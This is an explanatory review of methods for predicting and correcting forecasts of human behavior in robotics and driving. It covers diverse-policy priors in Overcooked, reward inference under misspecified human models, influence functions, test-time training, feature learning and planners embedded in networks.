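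Training has to make the policies both good and varied. Rewarding only high scores would push every z toward the same excellent play, and rewarding only variety would produce nonsense. The ideal objective is the average of βJ(π) plus the entropy of the distribution, which measures its variety. Nobody can compute that entropy directly for such a large space, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generated policies from completely random ones. Its score d(π) is high for policies that look unlike random ones, and the policy network maximizes

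average of [β J(π) − d(π)]

In each state, the random policies usually favor one action strongly, which builds in the assumption that people do the same thing when the same situation returns.

The remaining step is to infer a player's policy during a game. Laidlaw and Dragan drew 50,000 policies from the network and had each play a game. They then trained a transformer only on these simulated games to predict the next action from everything earlier in the game. Given the first minute of a real game, the transformer can use that player's habits to predict the next minute.

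On the recordings of real players, this predictor was nearly as good as behavior cloning by log-likelihood, although it had used no human training data and each game lasted only about three minutes. With "stay" actions excluded, its top prediction matched the player's action slightly less often than the cloned network's did. Knowing the reward mattered, because a version that started from random policies without it predicted poorly once "stay" actions were removed. That version had seemed to do well mostly because it predicted "stay".

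### What the kitchen experiments leave open

The method requires a known reward. Overcooked has an explicit score, but at the bench, a builder has to guess or estimate what a person cares about. The tomato player shows how relying on a known reward can fail even in a game with a score. The network also needs a simulator and new training for every kitchen, so changing the layout requires computing time but no recordings.

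The evidence is weaker for teamwork than for prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan trained agents to cooperate with partners drawn from the distribution, then tested them with a behavior-cloned model of a person, not with real people. These agents did consistently better than agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners and almost as well as those trained with behavior-cloned ones. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising if adapting to habits is the main advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train.

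Shared habits seem to explain a good part of how people play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on several conventions for the ring-shaped kitchen, such as which way to walk, and paired it with people. Of 5,000 moments in these games, 2,349 fit a single convention with a probability above one half.

People also change their habits as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on suboptimal people, including Laidlaw and Dragan's, assumes a fixed policy. The paper studies how to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning how to get it. If a new worker at the bench passes the box on the left for a day and then discovers the shorter way, this approach would describe the worker better than a model with a permanent habit.

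### Tests of unusual situations

An average score can hide failures in rare situations. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering. Each test puts an Overcooked agent in a situation with an obvious right answer. For example, a finished soup is on a counter, or the agent is holding the wrong object. In other tests, the agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, and it should step aside. In still others, the partner acts at random or has left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the work.

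No agent trained with reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent. A hand-built agent, which lists the open tasks, picks one and plans its movements, scored 86 percent on tests with unusual states and 95 percent on tests with unusual partners. It scored 75 percent on tests that should require remembering the partner's behavior, although it has almost no memory. The same researchers designed the tests and the planning agent, and tests with one clear answer suit a planner. Still, the gap is large, and something as trivial as irrelevant dishes on a counter could confuse the learned agents.

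Knott and colleagues also used versions of the planning agent, with human-like slowness and errors, as practice partners. Although a planner can play reliably, these versions were not consistently better to learn from than cloned partners. Practicing with one planning partner sometimes made an agent better at handling unusual states than practicing with one cloned partner. But starting practice games from situations in human recordings helped about as much, and adding a planning partner to that gave no further benefit. A group of 20 cloned partners improved both the test results and the average score, while a group of planning partners had no effect or made things worse. The researchers suspect that the planning partners differed so much that the agents could not learn to work with all of them.

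The unit tests and the average score often led to different conclusions. Starting from recorded situations improved the unit-test results but left the average score unchanged or lower, so a developer who looked only at the average would have rejected this method.

### How far a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward

If a builder estimates the costs from recordings, a wrong assumption about how people choose will distort those costs and therefore the planner's forecasts in every new layout. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference under the right model of a person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and the irrationality sometimes made rewards easier to infer.

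One of its examples is a person who looks only a few steps ahead. The person takes a small reward nearby because a larger one far away is beyond their horizon. A Boltzmann model instead infers that the near reward must be worth almost as much as the far one.

Being wrong about which options a person had can be worse. Suppose a robot arm blocks a new screwdriver, so the person picks up an old one. If the robot assumes that both were within reach, it will infer that the person prefers the old one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes, as measured by the true reward, and the robot's estimate moves toward the opposite of what the person wants. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a builder who is unsure of the options may be able to choose the safer error.

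These examples involve large errors in the human model, but every human model is at least slightly wrong, so the effect of small errors matters too. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two results with opposite implications. One is that when actions are continuous, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is as close to the model as we like but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the recordings, so the construction is unlikely to describe anyone real.

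The more hopeful result requires that probabilities respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising the value of the cup makes a reach for the tool less likely, raising it further must not make that reach more likely again. Under this condition, with θ* for the true weights and θ̃ for the inferred ones,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(π* ‖ π̃)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy π* and the assumed one π̃, and c measures how sharply the probabilities respond. The theorem also assumes that the recordings would identify the true reward if the human model were right, which is a separate problem. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the bound on the error itself takes a human model with a quarter of the divergence.

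The constants can be too large for the bound to be useful. For people who undervalue the future, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in terms of the discount factor, the share of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. With three actions, rewards of at most 1, and a person whose discount factor is 0.9 when the model assumes 0.95, the bound is 60. A model could satisfy it while giving the person's actions a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰.

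The experiments are more reassuring. In simulated mazes and a moon-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the simulated players became more shortsighted, misjudged their controls more or had practiced less. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game and tried to infer the position of the landing pad from their play. Many players did not allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumes skilled play can wrongly place the pad at a crash site. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers blended more of the players' behavior into the model.

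This test had only one unknown number, and blending guarantees that the model approaches real behavior. Adding one bias at a time doesn't guarantee this, because a model corrected for shortsightedness may still omit a habit or a goal, which would then distort the estimated costs.

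## Tracing a wrong prediction to its cause and correcting it

When a predictor is wrong about a person, an engineer has to find the cause and fix it. An error is interpretable if the engineer can name the part of the model that produced it, and correctable if changing that part fixes the error without causing new ones elsewhere. People often confuse these two properties. An engineer may easily trace an error to a clearly labeled reward weight, yet changing that weight can be the wrong fix. A network may also improve after retraining even though nobody found out why it had failed.

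### One failure in a rational-agent model

Suppose the person at the bench is now sorting parts into two bins. The near bin is three squares to the left of the hand, beside the robot arm, and the far bin is six squares to the right. Either bin will do for the next part. The model assumes that the person chooses between them by the Boltzmann rule, with β = 1 and a cost of 1 per square:

P(far) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) = 0.047

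The robot therefore prepares for a reach to the near bin, but the person moves six squares to the right and drops the part in the far one.

To find the fault, the engineer computes how probable the model made this reach, then changes one part of the model at a time and computes it again. As in the earlier examples, someone heading for a goal moves toward it with probability 0.665 at each step, so

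P(reach) ≈ 0.047 × 0.665⁶ = 0.047 × 0.087 = 0.004

The two factors narrow the search for the cause. If the person wanted the far bin, the model gives this path a probability of 0.087, compared with 0.0014 for random moves, so it fits the hand's movement well. Its mistake was in predicting which bin the person would choose.

| Version of the model | Probability of the observed reach |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.004 |
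| Far bin missing from the goal list | 0.0000005 |
| Best-fitting β (about 0.9) | 0.004 |
| Penalty of 6 for reaching next to the arm | 0.083 |
| Person believes that the near bin is full | 0.087 |

The goal list includes the far bin, so the list is not the cause of the error. If the builder had left the far bin out, the probability would have been thousands of times lower. Changing β doesn't help, because a lower value makes the far bin a less surprising choice but makes six steady steps in one direction more surprising.

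The remaining possible causes are the reward weights and the assumed belief. Changing either one makes the reach about 20 times as probable, so the engineer cannot tell from this reach alone which is wrong. The engineer can find out by moving the arm beside the far bin. If the person dislikes reaching near the arm, they should now use the near bin, but if they think the near bin is full, they should still use the far one.

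Choosing the wrong explanation can fix one forecast but make later ones wrong. Suppose the person thought the near bin was full, but the engineer adds the penalty. The forecast for this reach is now right. Then someone empties the near bin in front of the person, who goes back to using it, but the model gives the far bin a probability of 0.95. The engineer could have caught this error by rerunning the changed model on older recordings in which people used the near bin even with the arm beside it.

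### The same failure in a learned forecaster

A network that also gave the near bin a probability of 0.95 has no goal list or belief to inspect, so the engineer can start with the training data. If 95 of 100 similar reaches ended at the near bin, the forecast was reasonable given what the network received. If the network's input left out whether the bin was full, the engineer has to add that information before retraining.

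"Similar" should mean similar to the network, which may not match what looks similar to a person. The most direct test is to remove a training example, retrain and see how the forecast changes, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the near bin, then removing example i from n examples changes it by approximately

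Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how strongly the loss resists a change in the network's weights. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this estimate to relate a robot's performance to individual training examples.

These estimates can be wrong. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines related methods that follow a network through training and identifies three sources of error. For one method, the estimates were more accurate when the learning rate was low and for steps near the end of training. An engineer who deletes the recordings identified as the cause should therefore retrain the network and check that the forecast changes.

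The next test is to remove inputs, such as the arm, from the scene. If the near bin's probability drops without the arm, the network was relying on it. The test doesn't show why, and a bench without an arm may be unfamiliar to the network. The diagnosis may also apply to only one copy of the network, since the copies that Jost and colleagues trained barely agreed on which road users were helpful.

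Whatever the diagnosis, the usual correction is to train the forecaster on more examples of the failure. This can make its other forecasts worse, because a model can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *H2C* (2025), a driving forecaster learned several tasks in turn with no protection against forgetting, and its miss rate on an earlier task rose by about 29 percent after it learned new ones.

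The common way to limit forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training, but too many of them stop the network from learning the new behavior. *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting* (2025) reports that a refined version of this rehearsal reduced forgetting and improved accuracy on new scenarios. It used 11 sets of recordings from INTERACTION, the collection that Sun and colleagues used. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) reports another method that reduced forgetting by up to 74 percent on traffic from three countries. Both methods concern driving, and 74 percent is the best case, so an engineer at the bench would still have to retest the old reaches after each update.

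Wang and colleagues recommend making such updates routinely. The robot detects unfamiliar cases during use, stores them, and adds them to the next round of training. The detector in *Forecasting the Past* suits this purpose because engineers train it after the forecaster, without changing the forecaster.

### Supplying examples instead of retraining

A network can also receive corrections as part of its input, much as a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2025) did this for pedestrians with TrajICL, the method presented in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context*. They trained a transformer on synthetic video scenes, then trained it further with example paths alongside each input. Its weights stay fixed when it makes predictions in use.

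TrajICL chooses examples by searching earlier recordings from the same scene for people who moved at a similar speed in a similar place. It makes a first set of forecasts with these examples, then searches again for recordings that match both the past path and the forecast future. Final errors were 10 to 20 percent lower with this search than with randomly chosen examples on the four datasets compared.

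The table compares TrajICL with fine-tuning all the weights of a similar network on the same recordings. It gives the final displacement error for the best of 20 predictions, in meters for JTA and in pixels for the other datasets.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Fine-tuned, all recordings | TrajICL, all recordings | Fine-tuned, 10% of recordings | TrajICL, 10% of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
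| MOTSynth | 23.0 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 22.2 | 20.4 |
| WildTrack | 36.3 | 34.5 | 28.3 | 39.4 | 35.0 |
| Stanford Drone | 18.9 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| JTA | 1.97 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.96 |

With all the recordings, TrajICL and full fine-tuning each did better on two of the four datasets. The paper's text lists Stanford Drone as a win for TrajICL, but its figures show otherwise. With a tenth of the recordings, TrajICL did better on all four. On WildTrack, fine-tuning on so few recordings was worse than no adaptation.

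The engineer would expand the bench's pool of examples with a few reaches to the far bin. The engineer can easily undo this correction by deleting them, and it can't damage forecasts at other benches, which draw on their own pools. It may not work early in a reach, because if the first forecasts all end at the near bin, the second search could mostly retrieve more reaches to that bin.

### Instructing a trained forecaster

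An engineer who already knows what the forecast should be can intervene between the two stages of the driving forecaster in *RetroMotion* (2025). The first stage predicts each road user's path separately. The second takes these paths as input and produces joint forecasts in which the paths are compatible with one another. Editing the first-stage paths gives the second stage an instruction, although the network was not trained to follow instructions.

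In one test, the researchers replaced the last second of each first-stage path with the true final second. Editing all six candidate paths reduced the final error of the joint forecast from 2.45 to 2.16 meters, about 12 percent, while editing only the most confident path reduced it by less than 2 percent. This is a weak response to being given the correct destination, since a planner with that goal would have ended its path there.

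The second test used deliberately crude instructions to turn left or right, drawn as quarter circles without regard to the road. The network adapted them. For left turns, the score for staying on the road rose from 0.64 in the instructions to 0.85 in the forecasts, and the rate of overlap with other road users fell from 0.23 to 0.18. In one scene where a car could not turn left, the network reversed the instruction.

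This helps when the instruction is poor, but the network can also override a good one. If the engineer moves the end of the forecast to the far bin but the training data contain few reaches there, the second stage might pull the predicted path back toward the near bin.

### Directions inside the network

A more ambitious approach is to find parts of a network that have a known meaning and can be adjusted. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, looked for such parts in three transformers that forecast driving. They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read properties such as speed and direction from each network's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while making a forecast. The probes were accurate, which suggests that the activations represent these properties in an orderly way.

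The researchers collected activations for opposite cases, such as fast and slow road users, and extracted the main direction in which the two groups differ. Adding a multiple of this "control vector" to the activations raises or lowers the predicted speed. They refined the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into more distinct components. With the refined vectors, a setting of −50 lowered the predicted speed by about 50 percent.

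To test this as a correction, Taş and Wagner altered Waymo recordings so that everyone's future speed was about half the original. The minADE over six predictions was 3.27 meters without the control vector and 1.17 meters with it set to −50. They knew the size of the slowdown and chose −50 to match it, but settings of −30 and −70 also roughly halved the error.

The control vectors' labels are not exact. The directions for speed, acceleration and changing a pedestrian into a vehicle were within 12 degrees of one another, so a vector labeled "slower" also moves the activations toward "more like a pedestrian". The method's precision also varies with the training data. For a model trained on Waymo, the probe identified speed correctly 94.5 percent of the time, and the simplest control vector changed speed almost in proportion to its setting (R² = 0.97). For the same design trained on Argoverse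 2, the figures were 75.3 percent and 0.28.

These dials also describe movement rather than its causes. An engineer could use one to make the predicted hand turn right, but the hand would also turn right in other situations, including when the person wants the near bin. Nobody has shown a comparable dial for the belief that the near bin is full.

### Learning from each mistake during use

Test-time training skips the diagnosis altogether. A forecaster gets the correct answer for free a few seconds after each forecast, when the person has moved, and can use it to update its weights. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *T4P*, tested a version of this on driving data. Their network repeats four steps:

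1. It forecasts everyone's movement.
2. When the forecast period has passed, it compares an earlier forecast with what happened.
3. It also hides parts of the recorded paths and lanes and tries to reconstruct them.
4. It updates its weights to reduce both kinds of error, then makes the next forecast.

The network also keeps a small set of numbers for each road user and updates them while that road user is in view. These numbers can capture individual habits, such as a driver's tendency to brake late.

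For three-second forecasts, the average minADE over six predictions fell from 0.96 to 0.42 meters across three pairs of datasets, with training on one dataset in each pair and testing on the other. For six-second forecasts on three other pairs, it fell from 0.97 to 0.77 meters. On one of the three-second pairs, the error was 0.39 meters with the individual numbers and 0.58 meters without them.

The reconstruction step keeps corrections from damaging the network. On one pair of datasets, updating every layer using forecast errors alone gave an error of 0.94 meters, worse than the 0.86 from updating only the last part of the network. With reconstruction added, updating every layer worked best, with an error of 0.78 meters. These results all come from the new dataset, so they don't show whether the updated network could still predict the old one.

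At the bench, the robot would still fail to predict the first unexpected reach to the far bin, but it might predict the next ones. The engineer would never learn whether the person was avoiding the arm or thought the bin was full. If the arm moved or someone emptied the bin, the network would have to make new wrong predictions before it could adapt again.

### Adding a missing feature to the reward

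If the reward function has no feature for closeness to the arm, no choice of weights can represent a person's dislike of being near it, so someone has to add the feature. Research on adding missing features mostly concerns the robot's own task, such as carrying a cup without passing over a laptop, but a predictor of human reaches uses the same kind of reward function.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people teach a robot a feature by moving its arm. To teach "close to the laptop", a person places the arm above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. Along this path, called a feature trace, every position should have a higher feature value than the ones after it. A trace with ten positions therefore gives 45 comparisons, without anyone having to assign numerical values. A network learns the feature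 from these comparisons, and the robot then learns how much weight to give the feature from ordinary demonstrations or corrections.

This took less human input and generalized better than learning the whole reward from raw positions with a deep network. The advantage was less clear when novices taught all the features in a simulator. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) allotted ten traces to each missing feature in its comparison, which gives an idea of the effort involved.

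Describing a feature in words can be quicker. ALGAE, the method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), shows a language model how the robot's best path differs from a human demonstration. The language model names a feature that could explain the difference and writes code to compute that feature. The robot then refits its weights and checks the new predictions against the demonstrations.

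A method that can only add features eventually collects too many, so FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), also broadens and removes them. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it might add distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The researchers scored the robot's behavior in small simulated grids from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). ALGAE and FLEX both scored 1.00 when a correction required only a new feature, but ALGAE scored 0.69 and FLEX 0.99 when it required all three kinds of edit.

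Over sequences of five corrections to a simulated robot arm, FLEX kept its high score, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated, even though each edit was readable. Twelve people who tried FLEX and two alternatives rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent. But FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, so it can fail with unusual personal preferences. It also doesn't use what a correction such as "stay even further away" implies about weights.

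All these methods need someone to notice that a feature is missing or poorly taught. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for signs of this in the demonstrations. If people consistently keep the same distance from the arm, the recordings probably specify that feature well. If the distance varies widely, the robot explains its uncertainty in words and asks for demonstrations that address it. When the goal is to predict people, wide variation could also mean that they don't care about the arm, and asking them would help settle this.

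### Why a readable reward can be false

In the bin example, a penalty and a belief explained the same reach almost equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem goes much deeper. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy π and includes all the person's biases:

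p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π for every possible state may still not know the reward function R, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Other pairs look less contrived. Let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p does with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

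(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who wants the part in the far bin and plans perfectly will act exactly like one who hates having it there and always picks the worst action by their own standards. Both will put the part in the far bin, and no recording, in any layout, could show which person is which.

Preferring simpler accounts gives us little reason to reject the second one, absurd as it seems, because a computer program for the first account needs only two extra minus signs to describe the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. By this measure, some useless pairs are among the simplest of all, such as a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify many biases and their sizes. The exact lengths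 depend on the programming language.

The reversed pair always makes the same predictions as the original, so it is harmless for forecasting alone. But a robot that used it to help the person would keep parts away from the bin the person wants. The reward for "doing whatever the person does" only restates recorded behavior, so it offers no guidance in a layout where nobody knows what the person does. In that respect it resembles behavior cloning more than a rational-agent model.

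Observers therefore need assumptions that they cannot get from the recordings. If they know that the person acts optimally, they can identify the reward by watching that person in enough different environments, except for changes of scale that don't affect behavior. For people who don't act optimally, Armstrong and Mindermann propose "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People judge one another's aims with some success, and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions.

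The Boltzmann rule is too strict for people with consistent biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call a compromise promising, in which a noisily rational planner has many adjustable parameters and can adapt to the person's systematic errors. Another option is to learn how people plan from tasks where the reward is known.

The same applies to the experiment with the bins. Moving the arm can separate dislike of the arm from a false belief only because we assume that the person is trying to place the part with little effort or discomfort. Our reading of the labels on a reward function therefore depends on an assumption about rationality, and a person may have quite different reasons for the same reach. Asking the person why they used the far bin adds evidence, but we must also assume that people know their own reasons and report them honestly.

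### The missing comparison of costs

No study seems to have measured the effort or time needed to correct both a learned forecaster and a rational-agent model. The closest studies each compare methods within one family: Bobu and colleagues compared two ways to learn a reward, and Fujii and colleagues compared two ways to adapt a network. The effort and time these corrections require are also hard to compare, because ten feature traces take a person a few minutes, while a pool of recorded paths takes no extra effort but may take days to fill.

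A fair test would give engineers the same failure in both predictors, such as the reach to the far bin, without telling them its cause. It would count the recordings, working hours and computing time that each correction took. Both corrected predictors would then be run on the reaches they had predicted correctly before, and on a new layout where the same cause should produce a different movement. The new layout matters most for the rational-agent model, because it would show whether the engineers had changed the right part of the model or another part that happened to fit the original failure.

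## Putting goals and a planner inside a learned model

The hybrid that Sun, Jia and Dragan tested in 2021 switched between a separate network and planner. An engineer can instead put explicit goals or a planner inside the network and train the parts on the same recordings. Engineers hope that the learned parts will make the forecasts accurate, and that the explicit part, which they can read and correct, will keep the forecasts sensible in a new layout. The table orders the main designs by how much planning they contain.

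| Design | What training sets | What the builder fixes | What a user can inspect or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint network | The probability of each endpoint and the path to it | The method for listing endpoints | The list and its probabilities |
| Reward map with a planner | The reward of each square, and how a plan becomes a timed path | The grid, the possible moves and the planning algorithm | The map and the sampled plans |
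| Planner or game solver as a layer | Goals, cost weights and often the solver's starting point | The cost features, the equations of motion and the solver | The goals and weights |

### Predicting an endpoint first

The design with the least planning predicts where a person will end up, then a path to that place. With x for the past and the scene, y for the future path and g for the endpoint, the forecast is

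p(y | x) = Σ_g p(y | x, g) p(g | x)

A latent-variable model has the same form, but here each goal g is a real place. At the bench, an engineer could see that the network gave the tool a probability of 0.25.

Tran, Le and Tran (2021), in *Goal-driven Long-Term Trajectory Prediction*, built such a network for pedestrians. Their program labels the parts of a scene, divides the scene's border into regions and keeps the walkable ones as possible destinations. One part of the network scores each destination against the walker's past path and is trained to give the true destination a high probability. The other part predicts the path step by step, recalculating the weight of each destination at every step.

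The program makes a new list for every scene, so the network needs no recordings from that scene. Tran and colleagues trained on four of the five pedestrian scenes used for *Social LSTM* and tested on the fifth. The table gives the average displacement error in meters for three forecast lengths.

| Version | 4.8 s | 8.0 s | 11.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| No training on the true destination | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
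| Destinations not matched to the walker's past | 0.52 | 0.86 | 1.24 |
| No destinations | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.08 |

In 11-second forecasts, the network with destinations did better than one without them only if it had learned which destination the walker was heading for. Tran and colleagues write that destinations help even without this training, but their figures support this only for shorter forecasts. The explicit goals therefore affect the output, at least over long horizons. All the scores come from scenes the network had not seen, so we can't tell how much accuracy it lost outside familiar ones.

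This design has no planner, so if a box blocks the way to the cup, the network must have learned from recordings how people get around boxes. The design also blends all the destinations into one signal, so setting the tool's probability to 1 does not guarantee that the predicted path will end at the tool.

### A learned reward map with a planner

The pedestrian planner of Ziebart and colleagues computed routes to destinations, but such planners usually need a list of goals in advance and don't predict when a person will reach each point. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (Deo and Trivedi, 2020) addresses both problems. Its network gives every square of a 25 × 25 grid one reward for passing through and another for stopping there, so any square can be a goal. A maximum entropy planner makes each plan's probability proportional to the exponential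 of its total reward. A second network then turns sampled plans into smooth, timed trajectories.

Suppose the network assigns a reward of −1 for each bench square crossed, 3 for stopping at the cup and 1 for stopping at the tool. Both objects are five squares away. If we consider only the shortest plan to each, the totals are −2 for the cup and −4 for the tool, so the cup has a probability of 0.88. If a box adds four squares to the cup's route, the cup's total falls to −6 and its probability to 0.12. The planner will route around the box only if the network assigns a very low reward to the squares under it.

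Deo and Trivedi expect the rewards to transfer because the network computes them from local surroundings, so a sidewalk should get a similar reward wherever it is. But the network also receives the person's speed and each square's position relative to the person. These inputs help it predict that people continue forward, but they also allow it to reward squares on the left rather than those near the cup.

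### GoIRL step by step

Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *GoIRL*, brought this design to the level of current driving forecasters. It works as follows:

1. A network encodes the recent movements of the car and its neighbors, the lanes, and points spread over the drivable area. Attention layers combine this information.
2. A "feature adaptor" assigns the results to squares on a grid around the car and fills undrivable squares with zeros. Further layers shrink the grid to 25 × 25.
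3. Another layer turns the features of each square into a reward.
4. A planner computes a policy with nine actions, eight moves and one that ends the plan. Training adjusts the rewards until the planner visits the squares about as often as the recorded drivers did.
5. The program samples 600 plans. For each, a second network uses the features and rewards along the plan to produce a smooth curve.
6. Clustering reduces the 600 curves to six forecasts. Each cluster's share of the curves gives its probability under the planner.
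7. A refinement network shifts each forecast and assigns its own probability. The final probability is proportional to the product of the two.

The next table compares an ensemble of GoIRL models with other entries on Argoverse 1, where the task is to predict three seconds of motion from the previous two. Distances are in meters and are for the best of six forecasts. The Brier score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigned to the best forecast, so lower is better.

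| Forecaster | Average error | Final error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoIRL | 0.783 | 1.126 | 0.569 |
| Wayformer | 0.768 | 1.162 | 0.579 |
| QCNet | 0.734 | 1.067 | 0.626 |
| SEPT | 0.728 | 1.057 | 0.625 |

GoIRL assigned better probabilities than these networks, but QCNet and SEPT had lower distance errors. On nuScenes, the best of GoIRL's five six-second forecasts had an average error of 0.86 meters, versus 1.02 for the next best forecaster in the comparison and 1.45 for Deo and Trivedi's. The improvement over Deo and Trivedi can't come from adding a planner, since both designs have one. *GoIRL* attributes it to a more detailed encoding of the lanes.

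On familiar data, this is a clear advance. In the 2021 comparison, the planner was less accurate than the network, but a forecaster with a planner inside can now compete with the best networks.

There is much less evidence for transfer. The researchers edited recorded scenes to make part of a road undrivable. In one pictured scene, GoIRL's forecasts changed to avoid the closed area, while those of a supervised network called DSP did not, although DSP also receives the drivable area as input. Other pictures show GoIRL adapting in more scenes. The study gives no error figures for this test. Nobody drove through the edited scenes, so there is no true path to compare with, but the researchers could have counted how many forecasts entered the closed area.

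GoIRL also has no rule against driving through a closed square. The square's features become zeros, and the planner avoids it only if the network has learned to give such features a low reward. The network has probably learned this, because recorded drivers rarely enter undrivable areas. A network trained only on recordings of an empty bench would have no examples of people avoiding blocked areas to learn from.

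Some of GoIRL's published failures involve parts that the planner doesn't control. In one case, the predicted speed was wrong. The planner's steps have no fixed duration, so correcting the speed would require retraining the network that adds the timing.

### Removing the planner

*GoIRL* reports tests that remove several parts of its final stage, but none that remove the reward map or the planner. *Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for a related design, in which each grid square gathers information from the whole scene through attention and sampled plans again guide the final trajectories.

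On the Argoverse validation set, removing the reward map and planner raised the final error from 1.01 to 2.19 meters. Replacing them with an ordinary attention block gave an error of 1.49 meters, so the planner's benefit came from more than added computing capacity.

However, 2.19 meters is a very poor result for a network without a planner. LaneGCN, a 2020 network without one, had an error of 1.36 meters on the benchmark's test set. That set seems to be harder, since the full Foresight in Motion model's error on it was 1.20 meters. The ablation shows that this network depends heavily on its planner, but not that a planner improves a network designed to work without one.

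*Foresight in Motion* also trained its planner on three, four and a half, or six seconds of future movement, while keeping the forecast at three seconds. The longer paths hardly changed the final error but lowered the Brier score from 0.617 to 0.603. Training the planner on where a driver eventually goes apparently helps the model assign probabilities to the next few seconds. The paper's main experiments don't include a changed layout.

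### Training through a planner

In the designs with the most planning, a network predicts goals and cost weights, and a solver then finds the trajectory with the lowest cost. Training the network requires calculating how a small change in the cost weights would change that trajectory.

Let C(a, θ) be the cost of trajectory a under weights θ, and let a* be the best trajectory. At an optimum inside the allowed range, the slope of the cost is zero:

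∂C/∂a = 0 at a = a*

When θ changes, a* has to move so that the slope stays zero. Differentiating this condition gives

da*/dθ = −(∂²C/∂a²)⁻¹ ∂²C/∂a∂θ

The first factor is the inverse of the cost's curvature, and the second measures how the weights change the cost's slope. The solver can use any number of steps to find a*, because the formula depends only on the final point.

Suppose the robot arm is close to the cup, and a is how far the hand passes from the cup's center line, in centimeters. The direct route is at 0, but the person would feel most comfortable at 20. With θ for the importance of comfort, let

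C = ½a² + ½θ(a − 20)²

At θ = 1, the solver chooses a* = 10. The curvature is 1 + θ = 2 and the mixed derivative is a − 20 = −10, so da*/dθ = 5. If the person's hand passed at 14 centimeters, training adjusts the network to predict a higher θ in similar situations.

People also react to one another, and a game solver can represent this. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of trajectories in which nobody can lower their own cost by changing only their own trajectory. Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, made this practical with potential games. For two people, the solver minimizes a single function:

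C(a₁, a₂) = own₁(a₁) + own₂(a₂) + shared(a₁, a₂)

The shared term could be a penalty for coming too close. A local minimum of C is a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either person. The gradient formula above still applies.

This approach requires both sides to give equal weight to the shared term, which is a questionable assumption for a person beside a robot arm, since only the person can get hurt. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022) removes this assumption by differentiating through several coupled problems, one for each player. *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) also trains a network through a game solver.

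### When the solver stops in the wrong place

The formula describes how one optimum moves, but not whether a better one exists elsewhere. Suppose the solver finds a path around the left side of the box, but the person went right. The gradient can shift the left-hand path toward the box, but it can't move the path to the other side. Training may then reduce the weight on avoiding the box, even though the person avoided it. An engineer who later inspected the weights would find this one clearly labeled, but its value would misrepresent the person's preference.

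If the solver stops before it reaches any optimum, the slope isn't zero and the formula no longer holds. Geiger and Straehle note that when the optimum lies at the edge of the allowed range, the gradient often becomes zero, which can stop the weights from improving.

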